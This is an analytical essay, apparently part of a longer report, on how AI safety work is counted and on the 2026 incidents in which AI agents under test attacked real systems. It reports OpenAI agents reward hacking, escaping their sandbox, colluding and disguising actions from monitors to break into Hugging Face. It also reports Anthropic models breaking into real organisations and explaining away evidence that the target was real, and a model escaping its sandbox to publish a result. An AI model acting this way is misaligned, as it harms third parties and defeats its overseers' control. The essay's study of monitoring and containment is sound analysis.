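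Some of this work is made public in forms that the counts leave out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish about the testing and safeguards of their models. The GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, would not be counted, although it contains the results of jailbreak tests and outside evaluations. The exclusion makes sense for a count of research papers, since a system card is partly an advertisement, but it makes the count least reliable for the activity that Strauss and colleagues found to be neglected.

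Publishing habits can also produce false trends. Strauss and colleagues report a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024 and suggest that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If a company stopped publishing its work on monitoring but kept publishing its work on alignment, its research would appear to move away from deployment even if the research itself had not changed.

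A small number of papers on monitoring can mean that companies neglect it, that they do it in private, or that most of it is routine engineering. If companies neglect it, more money or regulation is needed, and if they do it in private, outsiders need access to what companies already know. If it is mostly routine, it may need no more research. The government R&D statistics described in the *Frascati Manual* would include some of the private work, because they measure spending and staff rather than publications, but they deliberately exclude routine operation.

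Strauss and colleagues propose to solve companies' secrecy by opening their records. Approved academics would see limited samples of the logs from deployed AI systems, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that shared data in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits, as American banks do when they report suspicious payments. Outsiders could then study these systems without relying on leaked or donated conversations. But chatbot conversations can reveal far more about users than bank transfers do, and removing names is often not enough to hide who wrote them.

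### What researchers mean when they ask for more

Another approach is to ask researchers directly whether safety work gets enough attention. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey and lists the earlier ones, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report.

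The surveys define AI safety research mainly by its aim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines it as AI research that primarily aims to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Any reduction in risk that more capable systems would bring anyway doesn't count. The examples include work to make algorithms easier for people to interpret for the sake of safety, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI.

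Respondents then say how much society should prioritise this research compared with now. About half wanted it prioritised more or much more in 2016, rising to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The questions were nearly identical in all three years, so a change of wording is unlikely to explain the increase, but the group of respondents changed.

The share of researchers who wanted more safety work was steady between 2022 and 2023. But they were answering relative to the current level, which was rising, with an especially large jump in publications in 2023. If 70% still wanted more after that jump, many of them may have wanted a larger field than they did a year earlier.

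The wording makes the 70% figure a poor guide to demand for technical research. Someone who thinks engineers already know enough but governments don't could answer "more" because of the policy example. The definition doesn't mention monitoring, staged release or incident response, so someone worried about deployed systems has to decide whether these count. They might want companies to hire hundreds of people to watch their AI agents and still answer "about the same" because they don't consider that work research.

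## The agent incidents of 2026: research failure or engineering failure?

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. The break-ins happened while the companies were measuring how well their models could hack, which they do to decide what safeguards the models need. The companies' reports bear on whether the missing work was research or the kind of engineering that tallies of safety papers mostly omit.

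### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI ran the test without its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access and was not permitted to communicate with the others.

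METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

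The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, using flaws in the company's systems and login details they found exposed online.

The agents were trying to get a better score. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their method as well. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their results.

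### What went wrong at OpenAI

An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release it and had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to reward hacking, persistence with apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Reward hacking was already one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda.

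Training had probably made the behaviour worse. Agents sometimes earned a reward after working round a restriction, and OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during one training run. At least one agent kept out of it, writing in its reasoning that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical".

The environment gave the agents a reason to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. The agents also shared one login for the service, so a flaw in the service could help all of them at once.

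OpenAI had programs that checked a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, its investigators had used hindsight to make their monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the monitors that existed in early July might have done less well. METR did not check the claim because OpenAI's investigation and remedies were outside its remit.

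The company's response was also too weak on several occasions. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator powers. They rebuilt it and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

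Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees and adds that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

### An open connection at Anthropic

Claude did not have to escape a sandbox in Anthropic's incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where Claude broke into real systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment supplied by Irregular, the outside company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although its instructions stated that it had none.

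Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't show how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. In many of the other runs, the connection may have been closed, or Claude may have easily found its intended target.

Three models were involved, and each behaved differently when it met signs that its target was real:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
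|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into one company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour | Considered that this might be the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
| An internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

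The most recent model behaved best, though it still broke into a real company before it stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

At the end of July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described them as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, because the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

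The revised diagnosis is more convincing, partly because of another incident that the August post covers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The access was deliberate, so checking the settings more carefully would not have helped.

Monitoring failed at Anthropic too. The company generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests. The earliest break-in dates from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic then acted quickly, stopping all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and contacting the affected organisations four days later.

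### A model that OpenAI held back

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is different because the reported fault was in the model itself. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report based on the *Wall Street Journal*. No customer had the model when OpenAI found the problem.

Deployment engineering could make such a model less dangerous but could not easily make it good enough to sell. A customer who wants an agent to manage files or accounts has to give it access to them. A sandbox can keep the agent away from everything else, but it can't ensure that the agent does only what the customer wants with them. Better alignment would solve that problem, and might well require new research.

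### Which missing work each definition counts

The July incidents don't fit neatly into a division between work before and after deployment. The tests were part of preparing models for release, and the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released. If deployment starts at the launch date, building a better sandbox for these tests is work before deployment. The narrow definition still excludes that work, because the definition leaves out everything involved in running the system, and a model with software tools is already running during a test.

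| Missing work | Where it was missing | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ways to train agents to stop when a task is impossible or outside their permissions | OpenAI, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic | Yes, if separate from building a product | Yes |
| Removal of faulty tasks from a model's training | OpenAI; Anthropic suspects it played a part | No | Yes |
| A check that the sandbox is closed | Anthropic | No | Yes |
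| Use of existing monitors on every risky test | Both companies | No | Yes |
| New ways to monitor large groups of agents | OpenAI | Yes, if separate from running a particular system | Yes |
| Clear rules about who must stop a suspicious test | OpenAI | No | No, because this is management |

Like the earlier comparison of definitions, the table does not cover whether the work is research. A budget reserved for research would not fund checking a network connection or switching on a monitor that already works, because both are routine.

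Neither definition covers the rules about stopping a test, although the software that stops it is technical work. Raji and Dobbe found the same gap in the fatal Uber crash, where managers could check on their operators but rarely did. At OpenAI, the alert on 27 June worked. People investigated it and connected it with the right test, but they let the test continue.

### What the companies changed

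OpenAI had changed its monitoring of another model before the attack became known. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and gave to some of its staff. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could publish the result on a public website.

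A monitor that checks each action separately can miss this kind of behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result nobody would approve. OpenAI paused the internal deployment and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can halt the session until the user reviews it. It also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks.

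OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The comparison is rough because the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing again. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

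The company published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The good result covered staff use of one model, while the attack came from agents under test. So the company already had a promising way to monitor long-running agents but was not using it in the tests that the attack came from.

After the attack, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on ways to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

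These changes delayed other work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In an update on 18 August, OpenAI said that many tasks involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Some research that counts as AI safety under the narrow definition therefore had to wait for engineers to build secure environments for it.

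In August, Anthropic announced that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, well before the company knew of any break-in. It had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

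*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety had 620 full-time equivalents worldwide. The 150 engineers equal about a quarter of that number, although their move was temporary and not everything they did was safety work.

The extra staff did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic admits that the effort did not cover its tests, especially those in environments run by other companies. It now uses a classifier that can block a model's attempt to leave a test environment, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers must confirm that the sandbox is closed before each test and that the task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can be false.

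### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a more general proposal that safety cases cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older industries in which failures can kill people.

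*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and train, as well as to deploy. The incidents of 2026 made the argument for doing this before release much stronger, since a model that no customer had ever used attacked another company.

Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case for the July test. To argue that somebody would notice an attack in time, its staff would have had to list the monitors running on the test, and they would have found that the chain-of-thought monitors were not among them. That alone might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox, and staff could have cited this as evidence that it would hold, but it failed because of flaws that nobody knew about. Writing a safety case is a good way to find forgotten precautions, but it can't supply evidence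 that nobody knows how to produce.

### Known engineering, or an unsolved problem

Preventing Anthropic's three break-ins probably did not require new research. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is ordinary work, and Claude could not have reached any of the three organisations if the connection had been closed. The models' behaviour still needs explaining, but the harm could have been prevented without that explanation.

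OpenAI could also have done much more with what it had. It could have stopped the test in June, or kept cyber tests switched off in July until it understood what the agents had been doing. It had a reason to remove filters that block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, but that was no reason to do without monitors that only read and raise an alarm. OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and those rules include giving each user as little access as possible. This fits the Singapore Consensus's judgement that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

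But the events of early July also show the limits of known engineering. Responders blocked the known routes and rebuilt the service, and within two days the agents had found another way out. Engineers routinely repair single flaws, but they have no routine way to build a sandbox that is useful for realistic work and can withstand thousands of agents finding unknown flaws. OpenAI eventually removed the shared service from that research environment, which is a reliable remedy but deprives the agents of something they legitimately needed to install software.

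Monitoring so many agents is also difficult. METR says the experiments launched tens of thousands of them. If a monitor raised a false alarm in only 1% of 30,000 runs, staff would have 300 false alarms to review. At half an hour each, that would take 150 hours, and tired reviewers may start to dismiss real alerts. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks. METR's investigators could not read the roughly 1,300 very long records they received, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

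The records may be misleading. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both could be true if the logs were intact but the commands in them were not always the ones that ran. A monitor that relies on such a log could still miss what the agent did.

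Using a monitor during training creates another problem, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Anthropic had to modify its new classifier for this reason before using it in training. How to use monitors reliably when training more capable models is an open research question, and it concerns systems that a company is still building.

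Research also has to explain why the models behaved this way. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, and some of this behaviour was much like that of OpenAI's agents. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in the real incidents.

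The experiment would count as safety research even under the narrow definition if one ignores where the 80 tasks came from. Anthropic had collected them while building its products, and a researcher working entirely apart from product development would not have had them. Finding and repairing such tasks in ordinary training is engineering, and Anthropic did a lot of it. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use.

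Known engineering would probably have prevented these break-ins, and it was the quickest way to do so. It is less likely to be enough for agents that are better at finding flaws and hiding what they do. There is evidence that OpenAI's improved monitors would have caught the attack, but its staff had already studied that attack in detail, and the company expects that future incidents may look different.

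Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the trouble began in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or falsified their results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the earlier incidents in training, where OpenAI now believes much of the behaviour developed.
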